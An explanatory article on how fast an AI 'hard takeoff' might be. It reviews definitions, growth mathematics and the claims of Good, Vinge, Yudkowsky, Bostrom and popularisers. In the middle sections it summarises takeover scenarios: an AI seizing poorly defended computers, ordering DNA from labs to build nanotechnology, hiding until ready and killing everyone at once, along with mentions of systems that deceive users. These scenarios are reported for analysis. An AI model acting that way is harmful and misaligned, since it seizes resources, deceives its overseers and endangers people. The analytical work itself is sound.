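# How fast is a hard takeoff? The overnight intelligence explosion and the claims behind it

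## What takeoff means and how its speed is measured

A takeoff is the passage of artificial intelligence (AI) from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A hard takeoff is an abrupt, fast one. In the best-known popular version, researchers leave a machine about as capable as themselves running overnight, and by morning it is superintelligent, meaning far better than any person at nearly all intellectual work. In another version, the same rise takes two years, during which the developer releases a stronger model every few months, newspapers cover each one, and legislators hold hearings. People have called both a fast takeoff, though the second lasts about two thousand times as long.

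### Takeoff, recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosion

Takeoff speed usually means the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) to superintelligence. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, credits this definition to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but finds both terms "very slippery" and prefers to measure takeoff by what AI does in the world. One could count, for instance, how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics make in each calendar year. This measure is clearer, but it also depends on how quickly laboratories and factories can turn an idea into a working battery.

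The mechanism people usually have in mind is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work that makes AI more capable, so each gain helps produce the next. The term covers both a program that edits its own files and one that designs a separate successor. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that writers use the phrase inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost everything people have invented. Others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated the process. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) applies it to everything from AI that helps a little while people do nearly all the work to AI that does all of it, and he includes loops whose gains soon fizzle out. His broad definition has the advantage of not assuming a particular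 speed.

In that sense recursive self-improvement has already begun. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026 AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people supervising it only in broad terms, and by August that share had reached 26%. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. At twice the historical rate, a year of progress takes six months, which is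 a large effect but far slower than a year of progress in a night.

The statistician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965 for machines designing better machines until they far surpass human intelligence. Recent authors have defined it more precisely, but in incompatible ways. Chan and colleagues define it as a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI capabilities going to infinity in a finite time. The second definition is a mathematical idealisation, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects it to come literally true. Five years of progress in five months, followed by a plateau, would meet only the first definition.

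*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process it drives, and the "singularity" as the hypothesised end state. "Takeoff" is the more neutral word because it names the transition regardless of what drives it. Human researchers could in principle bring about the whole transition with bigger computers and no self-improvement.

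### Reinvested growth and doubling time

Much of the expectation of speed comes from a simple piece of mathematics. Suppose a team of human researchers adds a fixed amount *m* to an AI's capability every month. After *t* months the total gain is

*y = mt*

which is a straight line. The researchers get no better at their job as the AI improves, so the returns are constant. Now suppose the AI does the research itself, and does it in proportion to its own capability. The rate at which *y* changes, written *dy/dt*, then depends on *y*:

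*dy/dt = my*

This equation describes a savings account that earns compound interest. Its solution is the exponential curve *y = y₀e^(mt)*, where *y₀* is the starting level.

In both cases, the system starts at 100 points and at first gains 10 points a month. The human team's system keeps that pace and reaches 340 after two years and 700 after five. The self-improving system grows at a rate of a tenth of its current level per month, so it reaches about 1,100 after two years and about 40,000 after five.

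The doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. For an exponential, it is constant at about 0.69 divided by *m*, which here comes to seven months. On the straight line, the first doubling takes ten months, the next twenty and the one after that forty.

The second equation doesn't imply fast growth, though. Its curve has the same shape whether the rate *m* is a tenth per month or a tenth per hour. A thousandfold rise takes ten doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, the rise takes almost six years. For the rise to fit into an eight-hour night, each doubling would have to take 48 minutes. An argument for an overnight takeoff therefore has to give reasons to expect both a feedback loop and very short doubling times.

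Measured doubling times in AI are currently months long. METR tracks a "time horizon", the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated the horizon's doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months, down from 5.5. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. The length of a takeoff can't be calculated from this rate alone, because nobody has established how many such doublings separate human-level AI from AI far beyond that level.

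The proportional case is also only one possibility. Ord discusses the general form that economists use, which in the present notation is

*dy/dt = my^r*

The exponent *r* measures how strongly present capability feeds into further improvement. At *r* = 0 growth is a straight line again, and at *r* = 1 it is exponential. In between, the curve bends upward but falls behind any exponential; at *r* = ½, for example, it grows with the square of time. Above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the one before, and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord illustrates this with a toy model that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published in 1985, in which AI systems speed up the computers they run on. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one, the third six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Some physical limit would stop the real process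 before then, but the model could still be accurate over a very large range of capability.

This is also why a feedback loop need not lead to an explosion. According to Cunningham and colleagues, progress accelerates without extra people or computers only if a 1% rise in the level of a technology raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the effect is well below 1% because ideas get harder to find. AI adds a second loop, in which better algorithms make a more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms. The researchers' model adds this loop's effect to the older one, and progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1%. Progress can stop accelerating later if computing power, data or a task that only people can do becomes the bottleneck.

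Doubling time doesn't show how long each round of the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. If a developer needs three months to build each successor, and each is four times as capable as the last, capability doubles every six weeks on average, but the whole gain arrives at the end of the three months and the next round cannot start before then. Ord proves that with a fixed generation time, growth cannot become infinite by a finite date, however large the improvement per round. An overnight takeoff would need either rounds that last minutes or hours, or a single round that produces nearly all the gain. Ord notes that the steps in many of the loops in AI research could last months or years.

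### Four meanings of "fast"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in 2026, "It's going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought" (The Decoder, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*). This could mean that human-level AI will come earlier than he had expected, that AI will advance faster from there, that progress will come in jumps, or that the rest of the world will feel the effects all at once. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

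People in the field use "timelines" to mean how soon AI will reach human level. Timelines are easy to confuse with takeoff speed because "slow" sounds like "late". A 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, argues that policymakers who hear "slow takeoff" will predictably think they have more time before advanced AI arrives. But someone can expect short timelines and a slow takeoff. Cotra suspects that many people who are not very worried about catastrophe now expect AGI soon and a very slow transformation of the world after it.

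Takeoff duration is the calendar time between a start and an end, and the number means little unless both are stated. One commenter on the LessWrong post observed that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another, so a two-year takeoff is slow by the second standard but not by the first. The commenter prefers to name the end points each time, and cares most about the time from when senior people in government realize what is coming to when a group of AI systems could take over if they wanted to.

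The scenario *AI 2027*, by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, for example, depicted a takeoff from the full automation of coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measured progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and at that rate the same takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR's estimate was right, the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. In either case, these forecasters, who are among the best-known proponents of a fast takeoff, describe one that lasts a year or more.

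A takeoff is continuous if capability rises without sudden jumps, but it can still be short. The LessWrong post predicts that continuous takeoffs will be faster on average, because AI will already be helping to build better AI along the way. A commenter there gave an example. Suppose the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ computing operations to train, superintelligence takes 10³⁴, and only steady growth in computing power separates them. Both amounts are enormous, so either could take a long time to reach. But the second is only about three times the first, so the two might arrive a year apart without any sudden jump.

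How suddenly the effects of a takeoff appear depends on who is observing. In the fast view that Cotra describes, AI that has fully automated its own research becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly improves. Then, within months, weeks or even days, it produces inventions that would have taken people centuries. Cotra adds that the AI's cognitive abilities could rise rapidly but smoothly over the same years. Staff inside the company would see fast, continuous progress, while everyone else would see a sudden jump. Chan and colleagues similarly note that companies today use their newest systems internally first, so a good deal of automation could take place without outsiders knowing.

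An invented example shows how the four differ. A company builds its first human-level AI in 2045, decades later than many people had forecast. Over the next eight months the system improves a little every week, without any sudden jumps, until it is far beyond any human expert. The company tells nobody, and then puts the system to work in a thousand businesses on a single Monday. Human-level AI came late, the takeoff was short, the progress was continuous, and the public saw the result overnight. It would be wrong to call this an overnight takeoff, because the system took eight months to get from human level to far beyond it.

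### Why the speed matters

Speed matters in arguments about AI risk because mistakes take time to notice and fix. If developers discover that a moderately capable system deceives its users or pursues the wrong goal, they can study the failure and change how they build the next one. Ord worries that larger jumps in capability between successive models would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that intermediate systems do. Chan and colleagues add that as people do less of the research themselves, they may lose both the expertise and the opportunity to spot problems.

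Some remedies are also slower than the dangers they address. Chan and colleagues note that AI might speed up the design of a virus and a vaccine equally, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each person. In computer security, attack and defence are both largely digital, so they might keep pace with each other. AI could also speed up safety research. The danger of a short takeoff therefore varies by field and depends on what people need to do in the time they have.

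That comparison depends on three terms. The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer reverse the outcome. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, however, Mowshowitz (2026) expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, and he distinguishes that loss from the time when AIs are visibly in charge. The warning window is the time between the first sign that people could act on and the point of no return. Correction time is the time people need to detect a problem, decide what to do, act, and confirm that it worked.

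## What Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom said about speed

The idea of a hard takeoff comes largely from four writers: Good, the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Bostrom. All four took a fast transition seriously, but they used different start and end points for it, and the times they mentioned range from seconds to centuries.

### A "very short transition period"

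Some people expected a quick transition before the phrase "intelligence explosion" existed. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, 2012) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". In 1949 John von Neumann had described a critical size below which machines can only build simpler machines, and above which they can build machines more complex than themselves and the process can become explosive.

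In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a 1959 research lecture for IBM, Good said that once engineers have designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they can put it to work designing a better one. He predicted that an "explosion" would then occur, machines would take over the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work.

Good also thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to the critical size. If so, the world would go from having no very useful machines to having many excellent ones after "only a very short transition period". This argument doesn't depend on machines improving themselves. An aeroplane engine can gain power steadily for years while the aeroplane stays on the ground, until one more small gain lets it take off. Similarly, machines could improve steadily in the laboratory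 and then suddenly become useful as they neared the critical size.

He wanted to make the transition longer, and wrote that research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers was especially important because it would "give human beings a chance to adapt". He never said how short "very short" was. His only estimate in years was for building a really useful artificial brain, which he guessed would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. That puts the machine's arrival between about 1972 and 1989, but doesn't estimate how long takeoff would last.

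*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the argument that later writers quote. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than itself. Good concludes that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that people would fall far behind. He argues that the first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

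When Yudkowsky quoted the passage in 2013, he stopped just before that proviso. The proviso matters for speed because Good was relying on the machine's advice about how to control it. If that advice is honest and comes early, people have less need to work out a method of control themselves during the explosion.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His premises establish that the first machine could design a better one, but an explosion also requires later improvements to stay large enough. Suppose the first machine's successor is better by 1 unit, the next by half a unit, the next by a quarter, and so on. Each machine is better than the last, but the total gain never exceeds 2 units. The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it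 can design. Even with that premise, the argument doesn't establish how long each round of design takes, and Good doesn't give a duration.

Good's starting point is also later than most people assume. His explosion begins with a machine that already far surpasses every human, so most of the passage from human level to superintelligence would happen before the explosion started. Good discusses that earlier stretch in terms of money, not time. In 1962 B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost". This gives no timescale, since doubling a budget might take a week or a decade. Good was also thinking of a very large machine, and he estimated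 that simulating all the neurons in a brain would cost about a hundred billion dollars.

Good does use one word about pace, "gradually". In a science-fiction story he had read, a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good answers that the machine could "gradually improve itself out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". This is very different from a program that rewrites itself overnight.

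Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. This forecast was wrong, but it was about when the machine would be built, not takeoff speed.

### A month or two, or a day or two

In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) came much closer to putting a time on the event. He counted from the point when technology first creates an intelligence greater than human. Computers might "wake up", or large networks might do so together with their users. People closely linked to computers might become superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

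Vinge expected rapid change by analogy with evolution. People can test ideas in their heads instead of waiting for natural selection to test them by letting animals live or die, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. A greater intelligence that could run such mental simulations at much higher speeds would be faster still, and it could create even more intelligent successors on "a still-shorter time scale". He wrote that the change would throw away all the human rules, "perhaps in the blink of an eye".

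That phrase describes how abruptly the old expectations would stop applying. People often quote it as an estimate of duration, but that reading is hard to sustain given Vinge's next sentence, where he writes that technological developments people had thought might take a million years "will likely happen in the next century".

In a later passage that is nearer to a forecast, Vinge expects the runaway to be faster than any technical revolution so far. He thinks the trigger may surprise even the researchers, whom he imagines protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters". He then asks what happens "a month or two (or a day or two) after that". He says he can offer only analogies, such as the rise of humankind, but answers, "We will be in the Posthuman era."

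Vinge's transition begins with the first superhuman intelligence, ends with a world that people no longer dominate, and takes anywhere from a day to two months. The overnight version keeps the day or two he put in brackets and drops the month or two outside them, which is about thirty times longer. Vinge didn't choose between the two and gave no calculation for either.

Vinge illustrated what speed alone could do with a prisoner locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that the prisoner would find a way out over a period of years, as the prisoner experiences them. At that ratio, ten years of planning by the prisoner would last a little over five minutes for the masters. But Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it was the interesting case, because a dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years might never reach a single human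 insight. His best guesses rested on "strong superhumanity", meaning minds that are better as well as faster, and he gave no rate for those.

Vinge expected decades of visible change to lead up to the runaway, which itself might take a day or two. He predicted that during those decades automation would replace higher and higher levels of work, radical ideas would spread faster, and true technological unemployment would finally arrive. He also allowed that the singularity might never happen. If the brain turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers believed, progress in hardware might level off before matching it.

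### Weeks or hours

Yudkowsky's claim is the closest to the overnight version. In a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he explained that by "fast" he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He called such a takeoff "FOOM", imitating the sound of something going up very quickly. His range includes a single night, towards the short end, but also a takeoff of three weeks.

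Yudkowsky began by distinguishing constant growth from reinvested growth. Throughout history, human brains have stayed much the same while knowledge and tools have improved. An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking also gets better at making further improvements. Yudkowsky argued that such a loop should either peter out quickly, because each improvement leads to too few others, or keep accelerating. For progress to stay at a pace that people find comfortable, the returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate. He thought that unlikely, and compared a gradual takeoff to flying through a keyhole.

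To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose the doubling time of an AI's ability could lie anywhere between a thousandth of a second and a million years. That range covers about sixteen powers of ten, and the stretch from one month to ten years covers only two of them. The argument depends on the assumption that nothing favours that stretch. If that is true, the doubling time will probably fall outside it, and the AI will seem to people either stuck or explosive. One reader of the posts disputed this, replying that people do all the early work on an AI and build its parts, which ties it to the human timescale at the start.

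Yudkowsky gave several reasons why an AI's progress might jump, including a sudden gain in resources. In his example, an AI runs on a thousand processors and improves so slowly that it would need fifty years to make the changes it already has in mind. It then gets far more computing power, either by taking over poorly defended computers across the internet or by renting it, while its methods stay the same. He supposed that 10,000 times as much computing power might make such an AI only ten times faster at improving itself.

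On those figures, the fifty years of planned changes would take five years, so an overnight takeoff would need further speed from feedback. Every later improvement now runs on 10,000 times as much hardware, so it has a larger effect and is more likely to lead to another. Yudkowsky claimed that this could turn a slow process into a runaway one, but he didn't estimate how long the runaway would last. He did note in the essay that our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold over five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. Those five minutes are the time the AI needs to occupy the machines, not the time it needs to become superintelligent on them.

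He also thought that hardware had run ahead of the theory of AI, a situation often called a hardware overhang. Processors in 2008 could take about two billion steps per second, roughly twenty million times the rate of a neuron, which fires perhaps a hundred times per second. Nobody knew how to use those steps for good thinking, so the first people to find out might see high-grade thought on Earth suddenly drop "into computer time". In 1965, Good had also expected computers to become much faster than the brain, by a factor of about a million, but he concluded more cautiously that the machine would probably also need a vast number of parts working in parallel.

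Yudkowsky also thought insight could cause a jump. He expected a break when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, which would mean being able to rewrite the standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, and not just edit its own code. He expected "the real FOOM" to begin there, though a more primitive cascade might carry the AI to that point. A reader pointed out that if the explosion has to wait for such an AI, people might get years or decades of warning. As in Vinge's account, a takeoff lasting weeks or hours would follow a much longer lead-up.

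Yudkowsky also mentioned the gap between humans and chimpanzees, who share about 95% of their DNA. A few final changes to the brain's design may have enormously changed what it could do. He called this only a light suggestion, because the two lines have been separate long enough to accumulate many complex adaptations.

Yudkowsky declined to calculate anything because he didn't believe that any mathematics could "predict quantitatively the trajectory of a hard takeoff". He expected real progress to include jumps, bottlenecks, windfalls and insights, and the feedback loop to magnify every small irregularity. A reader asked how, without quantitative predictions, he could say that the takeoff might last an hour or a day, but not six months. Yudkowsky answered that these were different problems. Predicting exactly where an asteroid will go is hard, he said, but one can still estimate the size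 of the region it must pass through to hit the Earth, and see that the region is small.

If one accepts that the keyhole is small, the keyhole argument is a fair answer to whether a gradual takeoff is likely. But it doesn't help in choosing between an hour and three weeks, and the overnight version depends on that difference.

### "Fast relative to human experience"

Five years later, Yudkowsky (2013) put the question in a form that people could try to settle. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he asks how much further improvement an AI gets from using its intelligence to become more intelligent. He borrows the symbol *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron in a chain reaction. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. He uses three values of *k* to sort the positions people take on the intelligence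 explosion.

If *k* is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". The argument is that many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. An AI that invests work *w* in itself then gets back only the logarithm of *w*. If *w* is 1,000 and the logarithm is to base ten, the first return is 3. Reinvesting it raises the total to 1,003, whose logarithm is about 3.0013, and further rounds barely change that number. In the accompanying scenario, people can build an AI as clever as von Neumann, but the easy discoveries are gone, and millions of copies achieve little more than one. Human workers remain cheaper, and life changes little for centuries.

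If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion". The world economy already behaves this way, since people reinvest what they produce and output grows roughly exponentially. In this scenario, AI gradually does more of the work and the growth rate rises. Yudkowsky cites Hanson's prediction that the economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. The upheaval would be unprecedented, but people would have "some chance to react".

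The "intelligence explosion" needs *k* to be far above 1 and returns prompt enough that the AI can reinvest them without first waiting for a new chip factory. The argument for this case is again evolutionary. It didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence don't seem to become exponentially harder. People have also never been able to use science to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons, as an AI could.

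In the accompanying scenario, the first AI to achieve lasting returns rewrites its software, or buys or steals far more hardware, and becomes much more intelligent "relatively quickly". By the time the easy gains run out, it is intelligent enough to work out how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, uses the proteins they make to build better molecular factories, and soon has its own nanotechnology and much faster processors.

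The only time stated in this story is the laboratories' turnaround, which was 72 hours at some of them. An AI that has to wait for even one such order spends three days on that step alone. Only the first phase could happen overnight, and Yudkowsky gives no number for it. Elsewhere in the paper, while criticising narrow definitions of self-improvement, he imagines a machine that works mysteriously on its own code "for a week" before it emerges with a solution to the protein problem. The example isn't a forecast, but it shows the sort of interval he had in mind.

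His formal statement of the thesis is looser than the one from 2008. He claims only that self-improvement could make an AI more capable at a pace that is "fast relative to human experience". From this he concludes that plans which depend on people reacting to AIs, and restraining or punishing them, are unlikely to work in the long run. This conclusion applies to a takeoff of months as well as one of hours, since a government that takes a year to agree on a response would be too late in either case. A commenter made a similar point in 2008, arguing that people might fail to react even over six months because the AI could stay hidden until it was ready to act.

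Popular versions of the estimate also leave out a condition. Yudkowsky asks how fast an AI could improve if it were trying to do so as fast as possible, with no obstacles beyond those already in the world. He deliberately sets aside government monitoring and AIs that prefer to improve slowly. He reasons, sensibly, that if even the maximum speed is low, nobody needs to design an AI that holds back. The thesis therefore describes an upper speed, which may not be the speed people would see. He also insists that a hard takeoff could turn out well or badly, depending on what the AI wants.

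He presents the matter as an open problem, which is a much more modest claim than "weeks or hours". He agrees with the researcher Anders Sandberg that there is "a notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur, and he proposes that each side write down its assumed returns so that people can test them against history.

In a 2021 discussion with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff, Yudkowsky spoke of everyone falling over dead "in 3 seconds". This is the shortest time in any of his statements, but it describes what people would see at the end, not how long the takeoff would last. An AI could spend months becoming capable of such an attack and then carry it out everywhere at once.

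In the other remark, Yudkowsky conceded that AI had taken longer than he expected to get from the level of a "village idiot" to that of Einstein. He had long argued that people exaggerate this distance because they only compare humans with one another. On a scale that includes chimpanzees and superintelligences, the village idiot and Einstein are close together, which suggested that an AI would pass quickly from one to the other. His concession weakens one reason for expecting AI to move quickly through the human range, though it doesn't cover the range above Einstein, where Good and Vinge start timing. It also shows how vague "human level" is as a starting point, since a takeoff timed from the village idiot began years earlier than one timed from Einstein.

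### Minutes, months or decades

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the terms usually used in the debate. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the book's fourth chapter, he distinguishes three speeds for the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

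The division matters because the length of a takeoff limits how people can respond. Over decades, they could train experts, set up new institutions and replace approaches that fail. In a takeoff of months or years, they would mostly have to use existing laws and organisations. In a takeoff of hours, they could rely only on precautions already in place when it begins.

Bostrom's labels have caused trouble because an eight-month takeoff counts as moderate in his scheme but would be very fast in ordinary speech and in much of the later debate. Weeks fall between his fast and moderate categories, so Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours" doesn't fit entirely within either.

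Bostrom also offered an equation:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort rises tenfold and recalcitrance stays the same, progress becomes ten times faster, but if recalcitrance also rises tenfold, the rate of progress stays the same.

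The equation can produce each of the growth curves in the previous section. If the AI itself supplies most of the effort, in proportion to its intelligence, then growth is exponential when recalcitrance is constant. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels out the added effort and growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential. Calculating a duration requires values for both effort and recalcitrance, and nobody had measured either for a human-level AI. A member of the reading group also observed that dividing effort by recalcitrance is just one way of making progress rise with the first and fall with the second.

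Bostrom expected effort to rise steeply as a promising project attracted people and money. The system would then reach what he called the crossover, beyond which it contributes more to its own improvement than people do. The reading-group guide shows how far an ordinary company is from that point. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, the company saves 0.05% of its working time, so the next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. That feedback is far too weak to notice. It would be much stronger if the search engine also organised employees' thoughts and did most of their work.

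Bostrom also gave reasons why recalcitrance might be low. A human-level machine might have spare hardware to expand onto, as Yudkowsky had argued, and if it read very quickly, it could learn a lot from the internet. One reader objected that such a machine would already have read most of the internet before reaching human level.

Bostrom also argues that if one key insight eludes programmers for a long time while everything else improves, then when they find it, "the AI might leapfrog from below to radically above human level". This quotation from *Superintelligence* is taken from *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a forum post whose author finds it grossly implausible that a single insight could be enough. If an AI does jump from below human level to far above it, there is no human-level moment from which to measure takeoff, and the duration shrinks to the length of the one decisive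 step, which might be a few minutes or a training run of several months.

Bostrom wrote that the base rate for a change as large and quick as a fast or moderate takeoff is zero, and that it "lacks precedent outside myth and religion". He raised this as an objection to argue against, because he thought the combination of rising effort and low recalcitrance would be new. He argued that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. People who cite him in support of a takeoff within hours leave out the moderate case, since a takeoff lasting two years would also fit his argument.

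### How much of the overnight version is in the texts

| Author and year | Start | End | Duration | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | No very good machine | A great many exceedingly good ones | "Very short"; no figure | Machines are of little use below a critical size |
| Good, 1965 | A machine far above any human | Human intelligence far behind | No figure in the argument | Each machine can design a better one |
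| Vinge, 1993 | The first intelligence greater than human | The "Posthuman era" | A month or two, or a day or two | The new intelligence drives further progress |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | An AI that can do AI theory as researchers do | Far beyond human ability | Weeks or hours | Self-improvement runs away and doesn't peter out |
| Yudkowsky, 2013 | The first AI with lasting returns on self-improvement | Its own nanotechnology and much faster processors | "Fast relative to human experience" | Large, prompt returns and no new obstacles |
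| Yudkowsky, 2021 | An already capable AI acts | Everyone is dead | 3 seconds | Visible effects only |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Human-level machine intelligence | Superintelligence | Minutes to days, months or years, or decades or centuries | The ratio of effort to recalcitrance |

Several parts of the overnight version are plainly in the original writings. Vinge wrote "a day or two", Yudkowsky wrote "hours", and Bostrom's fast category begins at minutes, so critics who attack a takeoff of that length are attacking something these writers described. The element of surprise comes from Vinge, whose researchers were only adjusting some parameters. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both include the idea that people would have no time to react.

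The popular version keeps only these short times and drops the longer ones given with them. Vinge allowed for a month or two as well as a day or two, Yudkowsky for weeks as well as hours, and Bostrom defended a range that extends to years. Vinge also starts counting only after a machine has passed human level, whereas the popular story starts with a machine about as capable as its makers. None of these passages describes researchers going home in the evening and finding a superintelligence in the morning.

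## How a fast takeoff came to mean an overnight one

Good gave no duration for the intelligence explosion, and Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom mostly gave ranges. Between 2015 and 2017, general readers encountered much more specific versions. In one, the takeoff lasted two and a half hours, in another a month, and in a third it began at nine on a Friday morning. All three were meant as illustrations, but some people who repeated them kept the times and left out the conditions.

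The popularisers didn't invent the short timescales. *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* quotes Bostrom, writing before *Superintelligence*, as saying that the step from human level to superintelligence might take "perhaps a matter of days rather than years". He expected reaching human level to be much harder.

Some early accounts for general readers took more care to state conditions. The website *Intelligence Explosion* compares a newly built AI to a baby that would "almost immediately flatline" if it had to improve itself. In its account, people have to contribute ideas until the AI can make improvements large enough to lead to others. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, a chapter from the 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, the documentary film-maker James Barrat describes the explosion as "a rapid increase in intelligence" and puts no number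 on it. He also complains that writers who quote Good almost always leave out the proviso that the machine must be docile.

### Urban's ninety minutes

Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, published a two-part essay on AI in early 2015. *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (Kottke, 2015) quoted a scenario from it. In the scenario, an AI reaches the understanding of a four-year-old child after decades of work. Within an hour it produces the theory that unifies general relativity and quantum mechanics, something no physicist has done. Ninety minutes later it is a superintelligence, 170,000 times more intelligent than a human.

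Taken literally, that number means the AI's intelligence doubled about seventeen times in ninety minutes, or roughly once every five minutes, if it started at adult human level. Nothing in the scenario explains this rate. The number isn't a measurement, and neither is the IQ of 12,952 that Urban also gives a mind of this magnitude. That IQ is only about 130 times the average score, which makes the number hard to interpret.

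Urban kept the decades of slow progress before the jump but dropped the condition that the AI can already do AI research, which a four-year-old can't. He explains the mechanism with a system at the level of a "village idiot" that has the goal of improving its own intelligence, reaches Einstein's level and goes on from there. Having that goal doesn't make the system able to achieve it, and Yudkowsky had started his explosion with an AI that could rewrite the field's standard textbook. Urban's scenario also leaves out anything people might do during those two and a half hours.

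Urban introduced the ninety-minute scenario with the words "this could happen", so he wasn't predicting it. Just before that, he wrote that many thinkers in the field considered it likely that AI would pass from human level to superintelligence very quickly. That claim was vague about speed, but a reader who combines it with the ninety-minute scenario comes away believing that experts expect superintelligence within hours.

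*The Path to Superintelligent AI* (2025), a summary of Urban's essay, makes a smaller version of this shift. It says AI could go from human-level to superintelligent in "potentially" days or even hours. The duration now applies to AI in general instead of one imagined machine, though the word "potentially" keeps some of Urban's caution.

### Alexander's month

In December 2015 a group including Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI, which they said would share its work openly. The blogger Scott Alexander (2015) argued in *Should AI Be Open?* that openness would be dangerous if takeoff were hard. In his example of a hard takeoff, a toy AI is as smart as a cow on January 1, and by February 1 it has solved one of the great problems of mathematics and started building a ring around the sun.

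Alexander was using a hypothetical example to show what the term means. His month also includes the climb from cow to human level, so the rise from human level to far beyond it would take only part of the month.

Unlike Good's mechanism, his doesn't require the AI to do any research. He suggested that researchers might have to discover only the few basic principles needed to build an AI as smart as a cow. They could then reach human level by raising the number of simulated neurons to a hundred billion, and superintelligence by raising it to a trillion. In support, he pointed out that evolution took twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but people took only a few tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons. This is some reason to think that the last stretch is short compared with what came before, but it doesn't show that it would take a month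 or any other specific length of time.

Alexander still included the slower alternative and linked the speed of takeoff to how people could respond. If AI "saunters lazily" past human level, he wrote, people can adjust many roughly equal systems until those systems cooperate. If AI goes quickly from cow-level to superhuman intelligence, developers can't rely on tests of the cow-level system, because a superhuman one has many more ways to cause trouble.

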